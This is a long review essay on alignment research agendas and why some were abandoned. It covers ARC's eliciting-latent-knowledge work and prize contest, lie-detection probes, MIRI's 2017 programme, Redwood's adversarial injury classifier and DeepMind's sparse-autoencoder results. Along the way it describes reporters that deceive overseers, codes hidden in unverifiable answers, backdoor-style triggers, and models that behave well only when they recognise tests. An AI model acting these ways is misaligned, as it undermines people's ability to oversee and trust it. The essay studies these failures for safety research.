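ARC's main worry is that a method might work on AI systems about as capable as people but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. ARC also expects to test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model. In 2021 models were too weak to show the problem clearly, although this reason matters less now that models have improved. Even when a counterexample doesn't lead to a better method, developers can learn from it what kind of failure to look for.

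Christiano doesn't regard theoretical work as a substitute for experiments. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted both to proceed in parallel. He also expected that turning a successful design into a working system would take far more effort than inventing it.

### From one counterexample to a verdict

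A method meets the worst-case standard only if it works in every situation that we can't rule out, so a single counterexample shows that the method doesn't meet the standard. Stronger conclusions, such as that the whole research direction is intractable, need more evidence.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| This method has no guarantee | One admissible situation in which it fails |
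| This method will fail on the systems people build | Evidence that such situations will be common, or that something will seek them out |
| No method has a guarantee | A proof that every method fails in some admissible situation |
| The problem is intractable in practice | Evidence that no method we could develop in time would work in the situations we will face |

A problem is tractable in the worst case if more work is likely to produce a method with a guarantee, and tractable in practice if more work is likely to produce a method that works on the systems people build. ARC's game tests the first kind, so a method can lose every round and still work on every AI system that people ever deploy.

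One of ARC's strategies shows how this could happen. The builder penalises complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. The breaker points out that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose a human simulator takes 10 billion numbers to specify, and a direct translator takes 1% as many numbers as the predictor contains. The penalty then favours the direct translator until the predictor reaches a trillion numbers, and the human simulator after that. The method fails the worst-case standard, but a developer whose predictors are well below that size could use it.

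Christiano and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote. They suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for real neural networks of up to a trillion, because most of a real network's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. Counterexamples of this type help developers by identifying a quantity to measure as systems grow.

In a review under the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement of the report, one reader found it strange to reject a proposal because of one counterexample. The reader preferred to rank proposals by how much they would probably reduce the chance of misalignment, and wondered what ARC would do if human-level AI were two years away and it still had no worst-case solution. With a deadline that close, a developer should choose the method whose known counterexamples seem least likely to arise. But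 that ranking depends on estimating those probabilities, and ARC adopted the worst-case standard partly because it didn't trust anyone to make such estimates about systems that don't exist yet.

### An algorithm that is slow only in theory

Computer scientists have long known that a method can fail in the worst case and still do very well in practice. One example is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 to find the best mix of quantities within fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The limits define a many-sided shape, and the algorithm moves from corner to corner, usually improving the answer at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner, which takes about 10^15 steps with 50 variables.

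Companies went on using the algorithm, because on real problems it usually needs only a few steps for each limit. About thirty years later, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why. They proved, for one version of the algorithm, that tiny random changes to the numbers in any problem make the expected number of steps manageable. Real data contain many small irregularities, so they almost never produce the bad cases. Anyone who had dropped the algorithm because of the 1972 counterexample would have given up one of the most useful methods in applied mathematics.

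The analogy is weaker for the SmartVault, because nobody designs a factory schedule to slow the algorithm down, whereas the AI searches for the plans with the best-rated videos. Suppose that one plan in a million would fool both the camera and the reporter, and that its video would look better than any honest plan's. An AI that tried ten plans at random would have a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan, while one that tried ten million would have a chance of more than 99.99%. Searching for high ratings is enough to find it, even if the AI has no wish to deceive. Random changes also offer less protection, because the search can favour plans that still work after small changes.

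The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A user can see that an algorithm is slow, stop it and try another, but when a human simulator fails to report a theft, the video and the answers both look as they would if nothing had been stolen.

The analogy does apply to the choice between reporters. Whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator depends on facts about neural networks. In ARC's basic example, nobody arranges those facts to defeat the builder, so they may turn out to help. A developer can reasonably hope that training will produce an honest reporter, but shouldn't hope that a powerful search will fail to find the flaws in a dishonest one.

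### Lucky facts and a better than hopeless gamble

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has defended work on methods that he considers limited in theory. Interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, can't explain a network's behavior where it relies on concepts that no person could understand, and he thinks such concepts probably exist. But interpretability might still work on very powerful systems if they happen to use concepts we can understand. Or it may be enough to align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then help with the rest of the alignment problem. He warns that researchers tend to slide from claiming that a method is useful to claiming that it will be sufficient, and that there may be no way to check whether such favorable conditions hold except by building the superintelligent system.

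Christiano thinks that relying on convenient facts is too risky if there is a fair chance of doing better. In *My research methodology*, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He wrote that his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science can surprisingly often either solve a problem or explain clearly why they can't. He recognised that alignment research may be different because its problems are much less precisely stated. Later that year, the ELK report gave his estimate of the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, which was about 50%.

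A commenter compared the method with the way researchers prove impossibility results in distributed computing, which studies networks of machines that work together. Nancy Lynch, who surveyed those proofs, advised against working only on impossibility proofs, because the task may turn out to be possible. She and her colleagues switched between looking for a proof and looking for an algorithm whenever they got stuck on one. The builder-breaker game alternates similarly, but work in distributed computing can end with a proof about an exactly defined task. Christiano had drawn a similar contrast with the theory of algorithms, where a researcher can write down every point and connection of a network that serves as a counterexample, while a story about the world always leaves things out.

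### When the same counterexample keeps winning

The ELK report works through nine strategies. Four change the training data, and five penalise features of bad reporters. Suppose someone started with a 50% belief that a worst-case solution exists, and thought that if one does, each strategy had a 5% chance of being it. If the nine were independent, seeing them all fail would lower that belief only to 39%.

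The way the strategies fail is more informative. Those based on easy scenes, the trusted employee and the AI assistants all fail against a reporter that simulates whoever supplies the answers, with the best understanding that person could have. The breaker barely has to change the counterexample from one strategy to the next, and we can predict that it will also defeat the next attempt to get better answers from better-informed people. This is good evidence of a barrier to that family of approaches.

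Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this pattern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider a trainer whose judgments are always correct during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If training does not favor any one of the systems that perform equally well, it may produce one that reports what the trainer would judge to be true instead of what the system itself believes. If the trainer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally across changes in its surroundings will copy those mistakes.

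The main theorem shows only that the training may produce the wrong system, so the training could still succeed. Real training finds some networks more easily than others that score just as well, and this bias might favour honest reporters or dishonest ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to training that examines a network's internal workings, as ARC's penalties do. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the concept mismatch that defeated the builder's last data strategy.

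The case for a barrier to the penalties was weaker in 2021, because ARC kept needing new counterexamples and some of them were shaky. For example, penalising computing time should hurt a human simulator, which has to reason through the whole human network to answer one question, while a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker could only reply that the training questions might be too easy for this to matter, and ARC did not rule out that harder questions would fix the strategy. But one counterexample did recur in a contest for outside proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it defeated two variants of another penalty by disguising the inner workings of the bad reporter.

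A breaker who thinks she has found a barrier could write down her counterexample before reading the next few proposals. If it defeats them without changes, even though they rest on different assumptions, the builder should stop revising and try to show that the situation in the counterexample can't arise. If that fails, the builder should look for an impossibility proof. Christiano counted a clear account of why alignment is impossible in the worst case as a second way for his research to succeed, because it would identify the facts about real systems that any working method would have to rely on.

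## What became of the work on eliciting latent knowledge?

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge was one of the first things the organisation produced. Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021, according to the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site. GreaterWrong, which mirrors such sites, dates ARC's follow-up to the report to 31 December, so the report took at most eight months. Its three authors could have spent at most about two researcher-years on it in that time. This estimate excludes Christiano's earlier thinking about alignment, which he had been publishing since at least 2016.

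### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ways of training an honest reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of an unlucky world. For example, once someone has tampered with the camera, there may be no later action that would reveal it. Entrants had to propose a method that worked in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible. A proposal that forced ARC to find a new counterexample would earn $5,000. One that ARC hadn't thought of, and that looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break, would earn $50,000. At the time, ARC said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

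*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. If the average proposal took 25 hours, which is a guess, the entrants spent a total of about two and a half researcher-years, slightly more than the report itself had taken.

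ARC didn't publish how many proposals were defeated by counterexamples it already had. Roughly, at most 165 were, because ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed, and 165 proposals won no prize. Some of the 165 may have failed for other reasons, such as being too vague, and ARC admitted that its judgments were inconsistent.

ARC said that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar they would be. It lists 29 entries under six families of strategy, 16 of them under one. Entrants in that family proposed training a second AI to do a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, with the help of the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. A reporter that simulates a human leaves out what the predictor knows, so its answers should be less useful.

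The breaker first replied that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only short answers that were consistent with each other. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides the code in answers nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Thirty such yes-or-no answers can encode any one of about a billion messages.

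This similarity makes the contest much weaker evidence about whether a solution exists. At the previous section's 5% chance of success per strategy, the nine failures in ARC's report lower a 50% belief that a solution exists to 39%. Counting the contest as 197 more independent failures would lower that belief to below 0.01%, but counting it as about seven, one per family of proposals, lowers it only to 31%.

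Some of the later counterexamples were also weaker. ARC said the far-side-of-the-moon reply relied on a substantial extra pessimistic assumption. Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a person watching the video would believe. ARC wasn't sure a computer could carry out its counterexample to this idea efficiently enough, so a developer might reasonably have tried the idea anyway.

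### From honest answers to explanations

After the contest, ARC turned from seeking ways to train reporters to explaining how networks reach their outputs. It used heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and that new information can overturn.

Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. Near n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n + 2 were prime independently of n, about one number in (ln n)² would start a pair, which predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million. The true count is 8,169. The assumption is wrong because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for this doubles the estimate, correcting for divisibility by 3 cuts it by a quarter, and continuing through the larger primes brings it to about 8,250.

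The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a formal system that could make an estimate for any computation, starting from an assumption of independence and revising the estimate whenever someone pointed out a pattern. ARC described finding such a system as an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, discussed using the system to define strange events inside a network, in the hope of raising an alarm before an AI turned on its users.

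In the SmartVault, such an alarm might use a heuristic argument to record why the predicted video shows a diamond on an ordinary day, which is that the predictor's calculations represent a diamond on the pedestal. Under a plan in which a thief leaves a fake, the predicted video is the same, but the recorded reason no longer explains it. Software could detect this mismatch and raise the alarm without asking the AI anything, so nobody would need to know whether a reporter was honest.

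The difficulty is deciding which explanations to accept. "The AI chooses plans whose videos look good" explains the picture in both cases, so a detector that accepted it would never sound the alarm.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope for a detector into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says he can't explain how the detector would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he writes that the idea is "mostly on the back burner".

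### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) narrowed its goal to predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Eric Neyman wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that this had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since he first interned there in 2022. He thought the new goal was more concrete than the old ones and more directly tied to useful applications.

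Random sampling is a poor way to find rare catastrophic behavior. If a model does something catastrophic on one request in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company that handles a billion requests should expect it about a thousand times. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs on language models with one to four layers, far smaller than commercial ones.

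Winer illustrates the alternative by asking what share of the whole numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and 520 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that half do and that the numbers are unrelated, so the results for the 1,000 don't change its estimate for the rest, and the overall estimate barely moves from 50%. This method doesn't assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC wants to avoid that assumption because a model might behave well in every test only when it recognises that it is being tested.

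Such an estimator is only as good as its starting presumption. If the presumption is false, someone has to find the missing pattern and supply it to the estimator.

ARC has made the idea work for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons with many units per layer and randomly chosen weights. In these simple networks, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The paper leaves several problems open, including very deep networks, narrow networks and, above all, trained networks, since a random network has learned nothing and so has no latent knowledge to elicit.

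Explaining a trained network requires finding the patterns that training put there. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

One obstacle had already come up in the contest, where the breaker defeated some proposals by disguising the reporter's inner workings. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could explain them by studying the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each pattern as it appears. Developers would then have to explain a model while training it, and couldn't easily do so afterwards.

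Another obstacle is that some of a network's behavior can't be explained by its internals alone. A model outputs that Canberra is the capital of Australia because its training text contained that fact. If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another. Winer proposes learning facts about the world from samples, since the world hasn't been optimized to fool anyone, while explaining everything the model computes from those facts. He says ARC has spent very little time on this part. ARC also directs readers to a series of posts on the obstacles to its plans by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there.

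ARC has recently started another contest, run with the company AIcrowd, for better estimates on random networks. In the 2022 contest, ARC's staff had to judge whether a story about an imaginary AI was good enough. Entrants in the new contest can check an estimate against the network's actual average, so failures will be much easier to interpret.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also find explanations for it. He gives the second bet less than an even chance.

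He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. In 2021, he thought there was a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK existed. Comparing the two estimates doesn't show how far his optimism has fallen, because a solution may exist without ARC finding it in time.

The case for continuing rests on the value of success. Christiano estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks few other projects are as valuable.

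Sceptics have long objected that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often with crude tricks, and that progress in alignment probably will too. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work up to broadly superhuman AI, in which case developers may lose control mainly because they apply those methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He wants ARC to prepare for the case in which the methods stop working and there may be only months or years to replace them.

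The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that it will keep working on theoretical problems like these until it becomes more pessimistic about their tractability or grows enough to branch out. It gives no date or test for either condition. Christiano writes that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. To turn that estimate into a stopping rule, ARC would have to name a result in advance, such as explaining one small trained network by August 2027.

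### Experiments on an easier version

Other researchers have asked the more practical question of whether we can read the true answer from a language model's internal activity when the model gives a false answer to a question people can check.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early method, Contrast-Consistent Search. They turned each question into a statement and its negation, recorded a language model's internal activity on both, and searched for a pattern that gave the two statements probabilities adding up to one, with one of the statements close to certain. The method never uses the correct answers, so it can't simply learn what human labellers believe. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the research, it scored 4% higher on average than asking the model directly, across ten sets of questions.

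But what an ordinary person would believe also flips between a statement and its negation, so a human simulator passes the same test. This experiment therefore shows that something like the truth is often readable, but not that the method would choose the truth over popular opinion when the two differ.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that built on Burns's method, worked on the problem Christiano and colleagues had posed. Its researchers made "quirky" language models that answer questions wrongly when the name Bob appears in the prompt and correctly otherwise. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on prompts where the model was truthful and applied it to prompts where the model was not. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's scores on the two kinds of prompt, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

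They also tested a simple form of anomaly detection, which rated a randomly chosen untruthful case as more anomalous than a randomly chosen truthful one 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A detector this good might catch about 85% of untruthful answers and wrongly flag 10% of truthful ones. If only one answer in a thousand were untruthful, more than 99% of the answers it flagged would be truthful.

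These early experiments used small models with an artificial habit of lying. More recent work covers a wider range of lies, and in November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of honesty and lie-detection techniques on a varied set of models that its researchers had made dishonest. In all these studies, the researchers need to know the true answer to score a technique, so they can't test cases that no person can judge. The models also don't need concepts that people lack. In ARC's terms, the experiments cover the easy scenes and some of the scenes in which a trusted employee fools his colleague.

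### Is it intractable, or has too little been tried?

The Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers. If about that many worked on the agenda from the end of the contest to October 2026, they put in about 23 researcher-years. Adding the work on the report and the contest brings the total to about 28, though this could be wrong by a factor of two. If a tractable problem had a 2% chance of being solved per researcher-year, 28 researcher-years without a solution would lower a 50% belief that the problem is tractable to 36%. If the chance were 0.2%, the belief would fall only to 49%.

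This is too little effort to show that ELK is intractable. The experiments on quirky models also count against that conclusion, because probes recovered much of those models' latent knowledge, even on harder questions than the probes were trained on.

The evidence against a worst-case solution is stronger, but how strong depends on the method. It is good against methods that train the reporter only on people's answers, because nearly the same counterexample defeated each one. It is weaker against methods that look inside the network, because the contest's counterexamples to them sometimes needed doubtful extra assumptions. ARC's plan to explain networks while they are being trained hasn't failed a decisive test, because ARC has only recently had a version concrete enough to test.

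A critic could say that ARC has been retreating, first from asking whether the diamond is there to detecting anomalies, and then to estimating the average outputs of random networks, which have learned nothing. In Lakatos's terms, that would be a sign of degeneration. But the latest goal led ARC to predict that it could beat sampling on random networks, and it then did so. The criticism will be much harder to answer if ARC is still working only on random networks in August 2027.

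A funder has reason to give ARC that year, because the test is near and a few researcher-years cost little compared with what a success would be worth. Failure would be a good reason to stop funding the search for automatic explanations. It would be much weaker evidence against probes, which only need to find the parts of a network that track the truth and don't have to fully explain why the network behaves as it does.

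## Why have alignment groups given up their own agendas?

ARC changed its agenda gradually. A few other groups have said outright that one of their own directions failed or fell short, and explained why. These groups know best what they tried, and they had usually been the direction's strongest supporters.

### MIRI's 2017 programme

Since 2017, MIRI's largest focus had been a search for foundations that don't rely on gradient descent. The project also included attempts to work out parts of cognition that people could see into clearly, and experiments on particular alignment problems. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares announced that the project had "largely failed".

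MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. That figure covers the whole institute, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and MIRI didn't say how much went to the 2017 directions. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, since donors had given more than $6 million that year and MIRI planned similar spending for 2021.

Soares couldn't tell whether poor execution, a hard domain or a flawed theory explained the failure, and outsiders are in a much worse position to judge. MIRI kept most of the work private by default, so outsiders don't know how many people worked on it, how many approaches those people tried, or which results disappointed them. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how likely a sound programme was to have succeeded by 2020, so they can't tell how much the failure should count.

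MIRI's account of 2020 makes it a little more likely that poor execution was part of why its 2017 research directions failed. That year a number of its researchers left Berkeley to live and work together in quieter places. MIRI reported that research there had shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions and more changes of course, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 directions. Better experiments may only have exposed a bad direction sooner, but the improvement also suggests that the team had worked less well in the previous three years.

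MIRI was scaling back only the 2017 directions, not agent foundations, its separate programme on the theory of how a reasoning system plans, decides and thinks about itself. MIRI staff clarified this after some readers took the announcement to mean that the institute had abandoned that programme. Its theorists kept publishing. In 2020, for example, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. The failure Soares announced is therefore not evidence about agent foundations.

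MIRI didn't replace the 2017 programme with another of the same size. In 2021 and 2022 it looked for more promising plans and gave small-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 work. One staff member wrote that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment, and that it would help to fund any neglected idea that offered even a little hope. He thought the 2017 directions might still meet that standard.

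MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, then wrote in an early 2024 strategy update that the institute now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it had expected. A colleague dissented in the same document, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

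MIRI had given up on one approach by 2020, and by 2024 it was close to giving up on solving alignment in the time available. Soares and Yudkowsky went furthest, arguing that people shouldn't attempt alignment until they have made themselves more intelligent. MIRI's broader pessimism rests on its view that the whole field had made little progress and mostly avoided the hard parts. Outsiders can check that claim against published work, but they can't tell how much further support the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme gives it.

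### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research published far more about a smaller failure. Its researchers wanted an AI system that would never, as far as they could tell, let through one particular kind of harm. They trained a classifier to read a story and a proposed continuation, and to reject the continuation if somebody gets hurt. Injury stood in for catastrophes that are hard to define formally. They used adversarial training, with contractors writing passages meant to fool the classifier.

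*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) reported that adversarial training made an injury classifier more robust to attacks by unaided people, automatic paraphrasing, and people with a rewriting tool. Four months after announcing these results, Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive.

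Injuries still got past the classifier in randomly sampled stories, no less often than before adversarial training. With the team's own tools, it took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave this passage a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

Redwood Research mostly blamed its own choices. The models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so the contractors described borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. It also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tools, which let many contractors keep using a simple trick that worked. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

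Redwood also chose its task badly. A classifier that doesn't understand a passage will miss an injury in it, however well its training went. A bigger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but the team would have learned little about alignment from it. Redwood concluded that it should have picked a task that only a capable model could fail, just as only a capable AI system could hack the data centre it runs in.

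For these reasons the team said it had not demonstrated a negative result, and it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to high reliability. A reader asked why, in that case, the project was over. Daniel Ziegler, who wrote the account, replied that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks for the time being, and that making all the changes would mean starting from scratch anyway.

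Any team can find mistakes in its work after a failure, and blaming those mistakes lets it avoid blaming the method. Redwood's list of mistakes deserves more trust than most because each item is specific enough to test. The team set out to investigate several of them on tasks that software can check automatically, including whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones and how often a model needs updating. Its original question, whether careful adversarial training can make a model almost perfectly reliable on a rich task, remained unanswered. A reader later asked whether anyone planned to repeat the work with the larger models released since, and nobody in the discussion answered.

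### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The best-documented decision to step back from an alignment method concerns sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity at any point in its processing is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one concept, such as a city or a programming language, so that the active patterns would show which concepts a model was using.

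Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a model really uses, so the team could not check the method's output directly. It instead tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task better than simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants something harmful, even if the request uses a jailbreak. The simple tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The alternative was a probe that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's patterns. The team expected this second probe to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a rule built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up quirks of the training examples.

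They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others of different kinds. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Others paired alarming text with an innocent request, such as to put it into capitals.

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activity | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder pattern | Couldn't fit even the training prompts |
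| About 20 autoencoder patterns | Did well on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity | Significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts |

The team then checked whether poor execution was to blame. Its autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations, so it retrained some from scratch on conversations and adjusted others. This closed only about half the gap. The team did find one use for the autoencoders, which quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. The team corrected this for every probe. That may have removed an advantage of the autoencoders, since the linear probes could otherwise have learned the formatting difference.

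Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone weren't enough reason to change course. Nobody yet knew which tasks suited sparse autoencoders, so a single failure was weak evidence against them. But other researchers had also reported failures at other kinds of probing, making models forget topics and steering their behaviour. If the method were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where it beats other methods.

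Bayes' rule supports this argument. Suppose a transformative method would lose to simple tools on 40% of tasks and an ordinary one on 90%. One loss lowers a 50% belief that the method is transformative to 31%, and four independent losses lower it to 4%. The real losses were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested another set of probing tasks and also found that simple baselines did as well as sparse autoencoders, but Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both studies.

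The team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for a while. It said it was "not committing to giving up", and that finding the concepts in a model's activity was still a crucial problem. It would return to this research if it saw a promising line of work or real progress on the method's main faults. It also conceded that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

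### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He pointed out that even a perfect autoencoder, one that broke all of the model's activity into human concepts, might not beat a linear probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder was. He also didn't count a linear probe as an interpretability tool when people use only its outputs. He saw the probe's better performance as evidence that interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought, rather than as evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular.

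Nanda replied that this experiment was only one reason he changed his mind. Several practical tests had failed, the method had accumulated faults such as missing concepts, and its successes were either contrived or limited to suggesting hypotheses. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but the gap was large enough to persuade him that the autoencoder hadn't found the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder was poor.

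This is Duhem's problem again, and one of the team's results helps with it. A linear probe still did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. That probe wasn't limited to a few concepts, so Marks's objection doesn't apply to it. The autoencoder had lost information that mattered for the task, which is a fault of the method.

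Marks agreed that some people had good reason to be discouraged. Many had hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually give an exhaustive and accurate catalogue of what a model is thinking, which could then be checked for danger. He had never relied on that hope, because he expected that if interpretability was going to be useful at all, it would already be useful while rough and incomplete. The same results should therefore change his view much less than the views of people who had been counting on the catalogue.

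In March, the Google DeepMind team stepped back from one method and named three other lines of interpretability work that it meant to pursue instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, described a much broader change, writing that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, the whole effort to explain models from their inner workings.

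The team did not abandon sparse autoencoders either. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of them covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The team had stopped trying to improve the method but still thought other people would find the tool useful.

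### Giving up on complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025, nine months after the post on autoencoders, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the much larger goal of complete reverse-engineering, which would mean working out everything a neural network does from its internal parts. Nanda's view had changed earlier. By July, when he recorded an interview with Wiblin (2025), he thought that picking up most of a model's concepts most of the time would be useful as long as other safety techniques filled the gaps.

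The team gave two kinds of reason. It was disappointed with the ambitious work, both its own and other people's. For instance, sparse autoencoders always leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error was going away. It also saw an opportunity, because models had begun to do things that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising when they are being tested. Simple methods worked surprisingly well on these behaviours.

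Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests because it had become better at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to being tested from the model's internal activity, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it, despite the years of work the field had put into them.

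In the December announcement, Google DeepMind's researchers responded to the objection "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" by saying that, in a strictly technical sense, they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They said they couldn't rule out success with more time and investment, but argued that one more researcher would achieve more elsewhere. That is a comparison of returns like the one in Gittins's rule, and it can hold even if the old direction is sound.

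The team also judged that it had measured its autoencoder work badly. It had ranked autoencoders by how accurately each could reconstruct a model's activity from a given number of patterns, but nobody could say what score would make one useful. This measure let the team see steady progress, yet the team thought it had learned little about its main question in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on the method. Bad measurement can also make a good direction look like a failure, as mislabelled test cases would for the foundation's monitors.

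To avoid repeating this, the team now tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if there are no promising signs. Anyone who wants to continue may extend the time once, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. The team doesn't consider switching approaches after two weeks to be giving up on the problem.

Two weeks may be too short for a fair trial. The announcement itself describes a project on how a model represents its role as an assistant, in which the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern. They then asked whether that pattern could make the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the project at about the time it began to produce results. The team treats such cases as exceptions, saying that the researchers had unusually good judgment and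 early access to new models.

Critics attacked the decision from several sides. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious programme was far from over, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the circuits inside networks. A commenter replied that full human understanding of a model is unattainable, because a model takes in so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all. Better descriptions of circuits wouldn't answer that objection, because it is to the goal itself.

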